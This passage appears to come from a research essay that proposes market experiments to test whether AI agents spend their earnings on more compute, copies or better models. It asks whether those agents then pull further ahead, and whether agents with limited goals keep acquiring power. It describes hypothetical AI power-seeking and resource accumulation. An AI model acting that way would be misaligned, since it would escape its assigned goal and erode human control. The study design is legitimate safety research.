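Stronger agents often gained more in these experiments, but none of the experiments tested the recursive step by letting them turn their gains into greater ability and measuring whether they then gained faster. Weak agents lost money by making mistakes and being tricked, but researchers haven't shown that a stronger competitor can leave a careful agent unable to support itself.

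A direct test would need markets where agents can spend their earnings on greater ability, such as more time to reason, extra copies of themselves or access to a better model. They should pay the prices that developers actually charge, because researchers who invented the prices could make a lead grow or shrink as they liked. In a second set of markets, agents could keep their earnings but would all have the same fixed amount of computing power. If the stronger model pulled further ahead only where it could buy ability, its purchases would be the likely cause.

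Some of the markets should contain two copies of the same model with different amounts of money. Since the copies would be equally able at the start, changes in the ratio of their money would help measure b in the growth equation. Suppose one starts with $1,000 and the other with $2,000. By the time the poorer copy has doubled its money, the richer one would have about $3,300 if b is 1/2, $4,000 if b is 1 and $5,800 if b is 3/2. Luck can also change the ratio, so researchers would have to repeat the test many times.

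Researchers could add a shop that sells computing power to either of two existing market set-ups. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) includes a market of five AI-run firms whose starting shares range from 5 to 35 per cent. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) compares markets in which one, two or four different models run four firms, and measures how the profits are divided.

To test for absolute losses, researchers could charge every agent a daily fee for its computing and remove any that couldn't pay. They could then run the same weak agents with and without a stronger competitor and compare how many survived. This test would be closer to plex's question about people, who also have to pay to stay alive.

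The agents' instructions would matter as much as the market. If every agent is told to earn as much as possible, the experiment can show what happens when all of them seek power, but not whether they would seek it without that instruction. Some agents should therefore have a limited goal, such as earning enough to fill a single order. If such an agent stopped buying computing power once it could fill the order, it would be behaving like Gallow's milk-fetching Sia. If it kept buying, that would be much better evidence for convergence on power than any account balance at the end of a simulated year.
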